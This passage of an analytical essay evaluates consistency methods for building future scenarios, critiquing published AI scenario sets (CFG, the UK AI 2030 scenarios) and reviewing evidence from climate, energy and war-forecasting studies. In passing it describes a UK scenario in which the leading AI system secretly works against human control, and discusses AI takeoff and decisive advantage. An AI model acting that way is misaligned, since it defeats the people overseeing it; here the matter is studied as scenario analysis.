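CFG acknowledges that judgements of plausibility and relevance depend on who makes them, and that it lost some variations when it grouped configurations into stories. It doesn't present its procedure as one that others can simply copy. Twenty outside experts, chosen to exclude people with direct ties to industry, commented on the drafts.

CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. The reviewers' comments led it to add a second ending, in which the rivalry settles into a long standoff. None of the nine parameters distinguishes between these endings, so going through the configurations would never have revealed the gap.

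The final stories also moved away from their starting configurations. CFG describes several rounds of revision but no second consistency check. A late change can easily bring back a combination the team had ruled out months earlier.

### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, prepared its first set of scenarios in 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how it grouped 27 uncertainties into five parameters: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and global cooperation. Each parameter had two extreme states, so there were 32 configurations. The team tested every extreme against every other and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and interesting.

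The report doesn't list the 19 combinations that failed or explain why they did. A few judgements may have ruled them all out. As an invented example, suppose the team decided that high capability can't coexist with open access, open access with safety, safety with low use, or low use with global cooperation. Those four judgements would leave 13 of the 32 combinations. A critic who disagreed with one of the team's actual judgements might want to restore several combinations, but can't find out which ones.

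The elimination also covered only the extremes, but the finished scenarios score each parameter from 1 to 5. "AI 'Wild West'", for example, has a 3 for both capability and use. Five parameters with five possible scores make 3,125 configurations. The Government Office for Science calls the two-state version unrealistic but necessary to keep the number of configurations manageable. That is fair, but scenarios with intermediate scores then need to be checked separately.

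The team worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the report warns that it may have missed some evidence and perspectives.

### The 2026 update

The update has six parameters. In response to reviewers' comments, the team separated job losses from AI adoption in the table. This is a good correction, because a firm can use AI everywhere and keep all its staff.

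The update's six parameters, with two extremes each, make 64 configurations. The Government Office for Science says it used the same methodology as before, but it describes ruling out configurations only for the original 32. For the update, it reports revising the parameters, rewriting the evidence, and testing the new scenarios in workshops and peer review, but it doesn't say how many of the 64 it ruled out. Four of the five updated scenarios are revisions of 2023 scenarios, and "Augmented Growth" is new.

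| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Some of the revisions were large. The scenario that became "Take-Off" went from 4 to 1 for safety, and the one that became "Open Frontier" went from 3 to 1 for capability. Changes of that size produce different configurations, so the earlier elimination of inconsistent configurations doesn't show that the revised ones are consistent. "Slow Burn" has an access score of 3 in the scenario itself but 2 in the list of changes.

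The team did publish some of its reasoning about how the parameters affect one another. For instance, it writes that slower progress may let open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, but that this isn't guaranteed. These notes describe which parameter values tend to go together without identifying impossible combinations, but they give critics specific claims to dispute.

### Capable AI that few people use

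In the updated set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The Government Office for Science says it generally assumed that better AI would be more reliable and trusted, so people would use it more. It acknowledges that highly capable AI could still have low adoption, for example if access is restricted or if laws, organisations and cultural attitudes limit its use. Fewer people would then lose their jobs than if adoption matched capability.

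In the 2023 set, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" combined very capable AI with low use, scoring 5 for capability and only 2 for use. The team merged it into "Take-Off" because both were about AI that doesn't behave as intended. The merger removed that combination from the set, although no judge had found it inconsistent.

This matters for departments that use the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care picked the three that assume high AI capability: "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". It wanted to know how deeply the health and care system would adopt AI, but people use AI extensively in all three. Hospitals could easily have excellent AI and still use it little, because of liability rules, old computer systems or wary patients. The department would have had to add that case itself.

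Five scenarios can't cover every combination of six parameters, but a short list of plausible combinations they leave out would help departments notice the gaps.

### Leaving out the government's response

Both sets of UK scenarios deliberately leave out new UK government policy. Departments use the scenarios to compare possible policies, which would be difficult if the scenarios already contained some. A doctor may similarly ask how a disease would develop without treatment, even though the patient will be treated.

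The Government Office for Science concedes in the first report that it is implausible to imagine the government doing nothing until 2030. Its scenarios assume this anyway, which is a problem if they are meant to describe what could happen. In "Transformation Economy", unemployment reaches the level of a recession, there are large protests, and AI is the decisive political issue, so it would be hard to explain why a British government introduced no new policy in response.

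A checker should record the missing response as a condition of the exercise and not count it against the scenario. But a department that adds a policy has to recheck the other assumptions. If the government made it expensive to replace workers with AI, for example, firms might adopt AI more slowly than "Transformation Economy" assumes.

The rule is also hard to follow consistently. In "Augmented Growth", the EU and the Five Eyes countries have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. The United Kingdom is one of the Five Eyes, so its government must have helped negotiate them. The scenario would fit a rule that excluded only new *domestic* policies.

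### Parameters that none of them included

None of the three projects has a parameter for whether the law still binds powerful people and organisations in their own country. The table compares their parameters with those of the running example.

| Running example | Kilian and colleagues | CFG | UK update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | Yes, four states | Removed as a cause of other parameters | Part of capability |
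| Decisive capability gap | No | Removed as a consequence of other parameters | No |
| Holder of the leading AI | Partly: who develops it and how widely it spreads | No | Partly: how concentrated development is |
| Rule of law | No | No | No |
| Obeyed international cap | Partly: three strengths of international governance | Partly: an agreement, but not whether countries obey it | Partly: global cooperation |

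The projects had understandable reasons for these gaps. Kilian and colleagues were interested in international security, and their governance parameters cover international agreements and companies' safety standards. The UK team chose what it calls a techno-political framing and advises readers to develop the social effects further themselves. CFG looked for parameters that would change policymakers' decisions.

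CFG treated decisive strategic advantage as a consequence of superintelligence, but superintelligence isn't one of the nine parameters either. The closest parameter is automated AI research, and a threefold speed-up of research falls far short of the ability to disable another country's nuclear weapons. Someone using the table therefore can't infer a decisive advantage from the remaining parameters.

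The question of who can enforce the law still comes up in all three projects. One of Kilian and colleagues' states is "monopolization", in which companies gain increasing influence over governments and, in the extreme case, escape their control. Respondents rated its likelihood at 0.63. The state also covers ordinary corporate takeovers, so the rating doesn't show how many respondents expected governments to lose control.

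CFG's ending "Silicon Blackmail" is entirely about this problem. Three American companies control about 85 percent of the market for advanced AI. When the European Union tries to strengthen its data protection rules, the companies threaten to withdraw their services, and the EU gives in. They do the same to American states that want to audit AI used in hiring and lending. Elections continue and people keep most of their civil liberties, but governments no longer pass laws that the companies strongly oppose.

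No company in this story defies a court, so the rule of law might still function under the running example's definition. The companies also have no decisive capability gap, since their power comes from being able to stop providing a service. If the story had included a parameter for the rule of law, it would have had to specify what happens if a court orders one of these companies to keep its service running.

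In the UK's "Take-Off", a partnership between the American government and the leading AI companies controls the most advanced systems and directs millions of AI workers. The scenario doesn't settle whether Congress or the courts could restrain this partnership. The leading AI system is also secretly working against human control, so the system may soon need restraining instead of the partnership.

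The court story would pass all three checks, because none of the tables has a place to record whether a company obeyed a court it could have overpowered. A yes/no parameter for the rule of law would fill this gap in CFG's table. It would double the number of configurations to 1,024 but add only 36 pairs of states to the existing 144, and checking the new pairs at two minutes each would take a little over an hour.

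## How well consistency methods have worked

People who recommend consistency methods may be claiming that the methods expose faults and gaps experts overlook, that different judges who use them reach the same verdicts, or that scenarios which pass are more likely to happen and lead to better decisions. One of these claims could be true of a method even if the other two are false. The evidence is reasonably good for the first claim and much thinner for the other two.

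### Faults and gaps in the climate scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which climate researchers relied on for more than a decade. The report describes four main storylines about how the world might develop up to 2100. In A2, regions are self-reliant, population keeps growing, and technology advances slowly and unevenly. A1 has versions that rely mainly on fossil fuels, mainly on other energy sources, or on a balance of the two. The storylines were partly meant to keep the numerical assumptions consistent. For instance, rapid technological change would not fit with stagnant incomes.

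In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) used cross-impact balance to check whether scenario storylines were consistent. They broke the storylines into separate assumptions about matters such as population and energy, which let them rank the storylines by consistency against a very large number of other combinations of assumptions.

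The four storylines varied widely in consistency. In its summary, the IPCC had described the scenario groups as "equally sound", after a large team had worked on them for about three years. Soundness covers more than consistency, but the description gave readers little reason to suspect that some storylines were much more consistent than others.

Schweizer and Kriegler also found that the set contained too few futures with highly carbon-intensive development. The IPCC's team had explored two fossil-intensive variants of A1 but merged them in the summary for policymakers, which left one such group out of six. The merger can only have made the shortage harder for policymakers to notice.

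Emissions in the following years suggest that the gap mattered. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by about 3 percent a year in the 2000s, compared with about 1 percent in the 1990s, largely because China burned much more coal. Schweizer and Kriegler published in 2012, when this was already well known in the field, so their result doesn't count as a successful forecast. Growth then slowed to around 1 percent a year in the 2010s. One carbon-intensive decade shows that the neglected kind of storyline was worth planning for, but it doesn't show which kind is right, because the scenarios run to 2100.

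Researchers later applied the method to the shared socioeconomic pathways, the five storylines that replaced the older set. This drew attention to social conditions, such as the quality of governance, that models linking the economy to the climate had mostly left out. This gap was a missing parameter rather than a missing combination of parameters.

Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, looked for similar results in what researchers had written about cross-impact balance in 13 reports. They concluded that the method regularly produces futures that groups miss when they write storylines by discussion and intuition, but they say only that the three case studies they cite, including the climate one, "seem to confirm" this. Weimer-Jehle invented the method, and many of the people quoted had chosen to use it, so this assessment comes from people inclined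 to favor it.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the workshops. A computer can list every consistent combination, while a workshop typically produces around four stories, so the computer's list will almost always include futures the workshop left out. A better test is whether the workshop's participants, once they see those futures, agree that they should have included them. They would probably agree about the carbon-intensive storylines.

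A consistency check can also show that a set of futures is too wide. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues describe a study of steel-making costs in China and Germany up to 2030. Its researchers found that combining their storyline elements in every possible way would have led them to misleading conclusions.

AI scenarios provide some evidence too. Checking CFG's table pair by pair showed that the definition of a "narrow" lead didn't match the exclusion based on it. However, CFG learned from its outside reviewers, not from its table, that an arms race might end in a long standoff. A team that can have either a formal check or a few critical readers, but not both, should probably choose the readers.

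### Whether judges agree

If two competent groups would fill in the same table differently, a scenario may fail only because of which group checked it. In most applications the judges discuss each pair of assumptions and record one answer, so a reader can't tell whether they all agreed or some of them gave in.

Weimer-Jehle and colleagues quote the researcher Eric Kemp-Benedict, who warns that the judges' worldviews influence the result of cross-impact balance, as in many ways of studying the future, but that its formal procedure masks this. They also cite Musch and von Streit, who observed that a group's "consensus" may be only a majority vote, or may reflect which members have the most power. One remedy is to analyse the dissenters' scores separately, which takes more time but shows whether the disagreement changes the list of consistent scenarios.

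The same review lists reproducibility among the method's strengths. The calculation is reproducible because anyone who starts from the same scores will get the same list of scenarios, unlike in a workshop where people write the stories by intuition. But a different panel might have given different scores.

To measure agreement, two judges fill in the table separately and someone compares the results. The share of cells on which they agree can be very misleading, because most pairs of states fit together and the conflicts are what matter. Suppose two judges each find six conflicts in the running example's 57 cells, with none in common. They still agree on 45 cells, or 79 percent.

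A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If both judges had placed their six conflicts at random, they would have agreed on about 81 percent of the cells. Kappa, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore about −0.12, slightly worse than chance.

Comparing the surviving configurations also helps, because some disagreements affect the results far more than others. One disputed cell can determine whether 18 of the running example's 72 configurations survive, while a one-point difference in a cross-impact score may have no effect.

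Scenarios can also be judged by whether outsiders can follow how the team arrived at them, which *The best of both worlds* (Kosow, 2016) calls traceability. A reader should be able to find out which future developments the team considered, how it thought they were connected, how it built each scenario, and why it chose this set of scenarios over others. The UK government's first AI scenarios fall short because nobody outside the team can find out why 19 of the 32 combinations failed.

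Kosow used interviews, process documents and observation to study two projects that combined cross-impact balance with computer models. In one, for Germany's environment agency, the models came first, and the researchers used cross-impact balance to examine the social assumptions behind them. In the other, about the future of Lima's water supply, cross-impact balance came before the models.

Kosow's main finding for participants, as quoted by Weimer-Jehle and colleagues, is that the method helps them analyse and reflect on their own assumptions. It also lets outsiders see and criticise those assumptions. But Kosow found that people must understand the method before they can trace its results, and that teams that try to save effort risk introducing bias. In the Lima project, both the modellers and the scenario writers lost some influence over the result.

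Traceability lets readers see exactly why a panel ruled out a pair of states. They may still think the panel was wrong, but both sides will then know which claim they are arguing about.

### Simulated experts, crowds and planning software

Large tables need more judgements than most panels are willing to make, so researchers have tried to replace the panel. Three works from 2026 do this in different ways, but none reports how well its judgements agree with a human panel's.

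In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulates a panel of five energy experts. The panel settled on 15 parameters with three states each, which require 1,890 cross-impact scores. At one minute per score, a human panel would need more than 31 hours. The simulated experts also gave a confidence level for each score. Unlike with most human panels, a reader who doubts a score can look up the argument for it in the transcripts of the three workshops, which run to more than 250,000 words.

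The simulated experts were instructed to be critical and not to converge too quickly. But they may still share the model's blind spots, so their eventual agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. The paper's 10,000 simulated pathways don't help with this, because they all start from the same matrix, and the model's confidence determines how far each score can vary. If the model is confidently wrong about something, most of the pathways will contain the same error.

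The paper presents its German study as a proof of concept. Researchers could learn much more about the judgements by running the whole workshop ten times to see how much the matrix changes, and by giving the same 15 parameters to human experts. The repeat runs would be easy, since the protocol is designed for them. The errors that Haqq-Misra and colleagues found in Claude's assessments are a good reason to do both tests.

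Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026), in *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, kept human judges but recruited them through a post on X for a study of what makes people adopt renewable energy. People counted as experts if they met any one of several conditions, such as five years' experience in the field or a conference talk about it. In two weeks 31 people qualified, and 14 of them finished the survey. Thompson and colleagues suspect the others gave up because it was long and demanding.

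The paper combines the 14 answers by taking the median for each score, which stops a few extreme answers from dominating but can also hide disagreement. If seven people think one state strongly promotes another and seven think it strongly hinders it, the median is 0, the same as if all 14 saw no influence. The paper doesn't report how much the answers varied, so readers can't tell which zeros reflect disagreement.

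The results wouldn't reveal much disagreement either. Each of the seven parameters could be high or low, and in the final matrix a high state always favours other high states or has no effect, and likewise for low states. With scores like these, the all-high and all-low scenarios will pass whatever the exact numbers are, and they were the only two that passed.

Thompson and colleagues wanted at least three scenarios because handbooks recommend three to five, so they loosened the threshold until a mixed one passed. They say the mixed scenario can offer a more realistic view of the future. But in their matrix, four of its seven assumptions have less support than their opposites, and the other three have equal support. If it really is the most realistic scenario, that counts against the matrix or the method.

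*Polyscene* uses an analyst instead of a panel to write down which events can happen, what each requires and changes, and which facts can't be true together. Planning software then finds chains of events that obey these rules. The method still relies on judgement, but the analyst exercises it in writing the rules rather than in assessing individual pairs. Two analysts might write different rules, and the paper doesn't test how much that would affect the results.

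Some of these judgements are hidden in numerical thresholds. For its study of possible wars, Polyscene classifies each pair of countries as friendly, tense, hostile or at war by counting and scoring a week of news reports. The researchers tuned the thresholds on eight pairs of countries whose relations in 2020 were clear. Indian and Chinese troops had fought a deadly border clash that June, but the rules still labelled the two countries neutral because the news in the week used was mostly about talks.

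| Work | Who or what makes the judgements | What the researchers compared the results with | Agreement with a human panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated panel | One language model playing five experts | Random variations of its own scores | Not reported |
| Thompson and colleagues | 14 people recruited on X | No other panel | Not reported |
| Polyscene | Rules written by an analyst | Events from 2021 to 2025 | Not reported |

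### Whether consistent scenarios come true

Ruling out a real impossibility makes the remaining scenarios likelier on average. If all 72 configurations in the running example were equally likely at first, each would have a probability of 1.4 percent. After the checker removed the 18 that combine a fast takeoff with an obeyed cap, each of the remaining 54 would have a probability of 1.9 percent. But this is true only if the removed configurations really are impossible, which a retrospective test would need to establish.

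Polyscene comes closest to such a test. Its software started from a past date, 1 January 2021, and looked for possible wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Of the 15 possible pairs of countries, it found five that could go to war in stories of up to five events. Three of those pairs had gone to war by the end of 2025: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two, Iran and Ukraine and Russia and the United States, had not. None of the remaining ten pairs went to war.

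Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2 percent of the time. But random choice is a weak baseline, since anyone who read the news in 2020 might have named the same three. The researchers also knew how events had turned out when they chose the countries and wrote the rules. They rightly present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test.

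The stories were less accurate than the outcomes they led to. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for help against Russia, but Iran actually supplied Russia with attack drones. For the Panama Canal, the software correctly found that some cargo might take another route, but attributed this to a blocked canal when the actual cause was drought. This would have been enough for a planner who only needed to know that cargo might move, but one trying to anticipate the move would have watched for a blockage instead of a drought.

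The software also missed an important event. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo and other manufacturers stopped production at European plants because attacks on ships in the Red Sea had delayed their parts. In Polyscene's model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock of parts. The stoppage was consistent with the model, but the software missed it because the researchers had limited each story to five events.

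The results don't isolate the effect of checking for consistency, because Polyscene also requires each story to be plausible, affect something the planner cares about, and end differently from what people expect. Testing whether the consistency rules help would require switching them off and seeing whether the software then produced more stories that never came true.

To test a consistency method properly, researchers would fix the table in advance, publish the configurations that fail, and wait to see whether the world ends up in one of them. A success means more when fewer configurations pass. In the Norwegian study of threats, only 12 of 768 passed, so a real attack that matched one of the 12 would be impressive. In the running example, 54 of 72 pass, so a future picked at random would pass three times out of four, and one success would be very weak evidence for the method. Researchers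 would need many such tables, on subjects where something changes within a few years.

### Whether they improve decisions

The most famous evidence that scenarios help people decide comes from Shell. Before Arab producers imposed an oil embargo in 1973, Shell's planners had dropped the cheap-oil future as inconsistent, and its leaders had thought through a disruption. But this is a single success story, retold because it ended well. Nobody knows how many companies prepared for consistent futures that never arrived.

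Planners also hope that scenarios will protect them from biases, such as considering only familiar futures or clinging to the first assumption they hear. *Polyscene* reports that the evidence on this is mixed, citing a review of earlier reviews. Even strong evidence would mainly concern scenario planning in general. A workshop might broaden people's thinking whether or not anyone checked the scenarios for contradictions.

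Weimer-Jehle and colleagues list seven strengths that users see in cross-impact balance, including better storylines, greater transparency and easier cooperation between disciplines. The list doesn't include accurate predictions or better decisions. This seems to reflect what users have been able to observe. They can see whether a storyline has become clearer, but they can't see how a country's energy policy would have turned out without the method.

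An experiment could help show whether consistency checks lead to better plans. Researchers could give one group of planners scenarios that had passed a check, and give another group the same number of unchecked scenarios on the same subject. Both groups would write plans, and independent assessors who didn't know which group had written which plan would test the plans against surprises that neither group had seen. The most useful result might be that the second group did just as well, because planners could then spend the hours that a check takes on something else.

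### Combinations that experts would have ruled out

Many combinations that informed people thought impossible have later occurred. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that for almost a century British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Many economists and governments concluded that a country could have high inflation or high unemployment, but not both for long. But in 1975 American consumer prices rose by about 9 percent while unemployment averaged 8.5 percent. A panel checking scenarios in 1965 might well have ruled out this pair, and so discarded every scenario that resembled what happened over the next decade.

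There are examples in politics too. In August 1939 Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact after years of denouncing each other. Japan's prime minister, whose government had been negotiating an alliance with Germany against the Soviet Union, resigned about a week later.

Even a rule that seems obvious can fail in this way. *Polyscene* explains its method with a deliberately simplified version of Shell's exercise, in which an oil embargo can't remain in force once OPEC, the cartel behind it, stops acting together. But only OPEC's Arab members took part in the 1973 embargo, while others, such as Iran and Venezuela, kept selling oil to the United States. A checker who took "acting together" to mean that every member takes part would have ruled out the 1973 embargo.

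Defenders of consistency checks can reply that a verdict is meant to express what the judges' best current theory implies, not a law of nature. Ritchey acknowledges this with the word "yet" when discussing the prevention of earthquakes. If the judges have recorded their reasons, others can revise a verdict when its reason stops being true.

For inflation, the recorded reason might have been that high unemployment keeps wages down and wages drive prices. Someone who reread that in late 1973, as the price of oil began to quadruple, would have seen the problem, because oil was now driving up prices too. A cross in a table with no reason attached would not have shown them what to reconsider. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already argued in the late 1960s that the trade-off between unemployment and inflation would disappear once people came to expect inflation. If the panel had also recorded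 its dissenters' reasons, it would have had that objection on file before 1973.

Cross-impact balance handles such surprises better than a list of forbidden pairs does. Suppose the judges score the effect of high unemployment as −2 on high inflation and +2 on low inflation. With no other influences, high inflation fails the consistency check. If someone then adds an oil shock that scores +3 on high inflation and −3 on low inflation, the totals become +1 and −1, and high inflation passes. A forbidden pair stays forbidden no matter how many parameters the checker adds, which is a good reason to mark an empirical conflict as "strained" unless the evidence against the pair is overwhelming.

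The reply is only partly convincing, because written reasons make an error easier to correct but don't prevent it. A finance ministry that had deleted the combination in 1965 would still have had no plan for it in 1974. Planners should keep a separate list of the configurations they exclude on empirical grounds and reread it from time to time. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues mention another option, letting people describe the futures they can imagine before anyone checks them, and then using the method to find out what stands in the way. People can then discuss a scenario that fails the check instead of dropping it.

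This objection is stronger for an AI takeoff than for inflation. Economists drew the wrong conclusion about inflation even with almost a century of British data, and nobody has any data on takeoffs. Judges have to rely on regularities from a world where people do nearly all the work, such as the rule that a leader can't govern if officials refuse to cooperate. A takeoff might change the conditions that made those regularities hold.

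There may also be little time to revise a verdict. Economists argued about inflation for years while it was happening, but in the court story AI goes from human level to far beyond it in eight months. A ministry that reviews its scenarios once a year might miss the entire takeoff.

Simulated judges could make matters worse. A language model learns mostly from existing writing, so it may well repeat whatever theory is popular at the time. The paper on simulated panels also acknowledges that its method doesn't explicitly represent breaks in how a system works. When its panel chose among possible pathways, the screening removed those with "large discontinuous shifts" that lacked a credible explanation. That may be sensible for energy policy, but the same filter could remove an AI takeoff scenario simply because nobody had yet explained how the takeoff would happen.

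A small precaution is to note beside each empirical verdict what would overturn it. In the running example, a decisive gap seems unlikely to coexist with the rule of law because nobody could force the leader to carry out an order that hurt its interests. The note might read: "Reconsider if the government gets comparable AI, or if the leader turns out to need its staff more than we thought." Anyone who uses the table later can then check those two facts without repeating the whole exercise.
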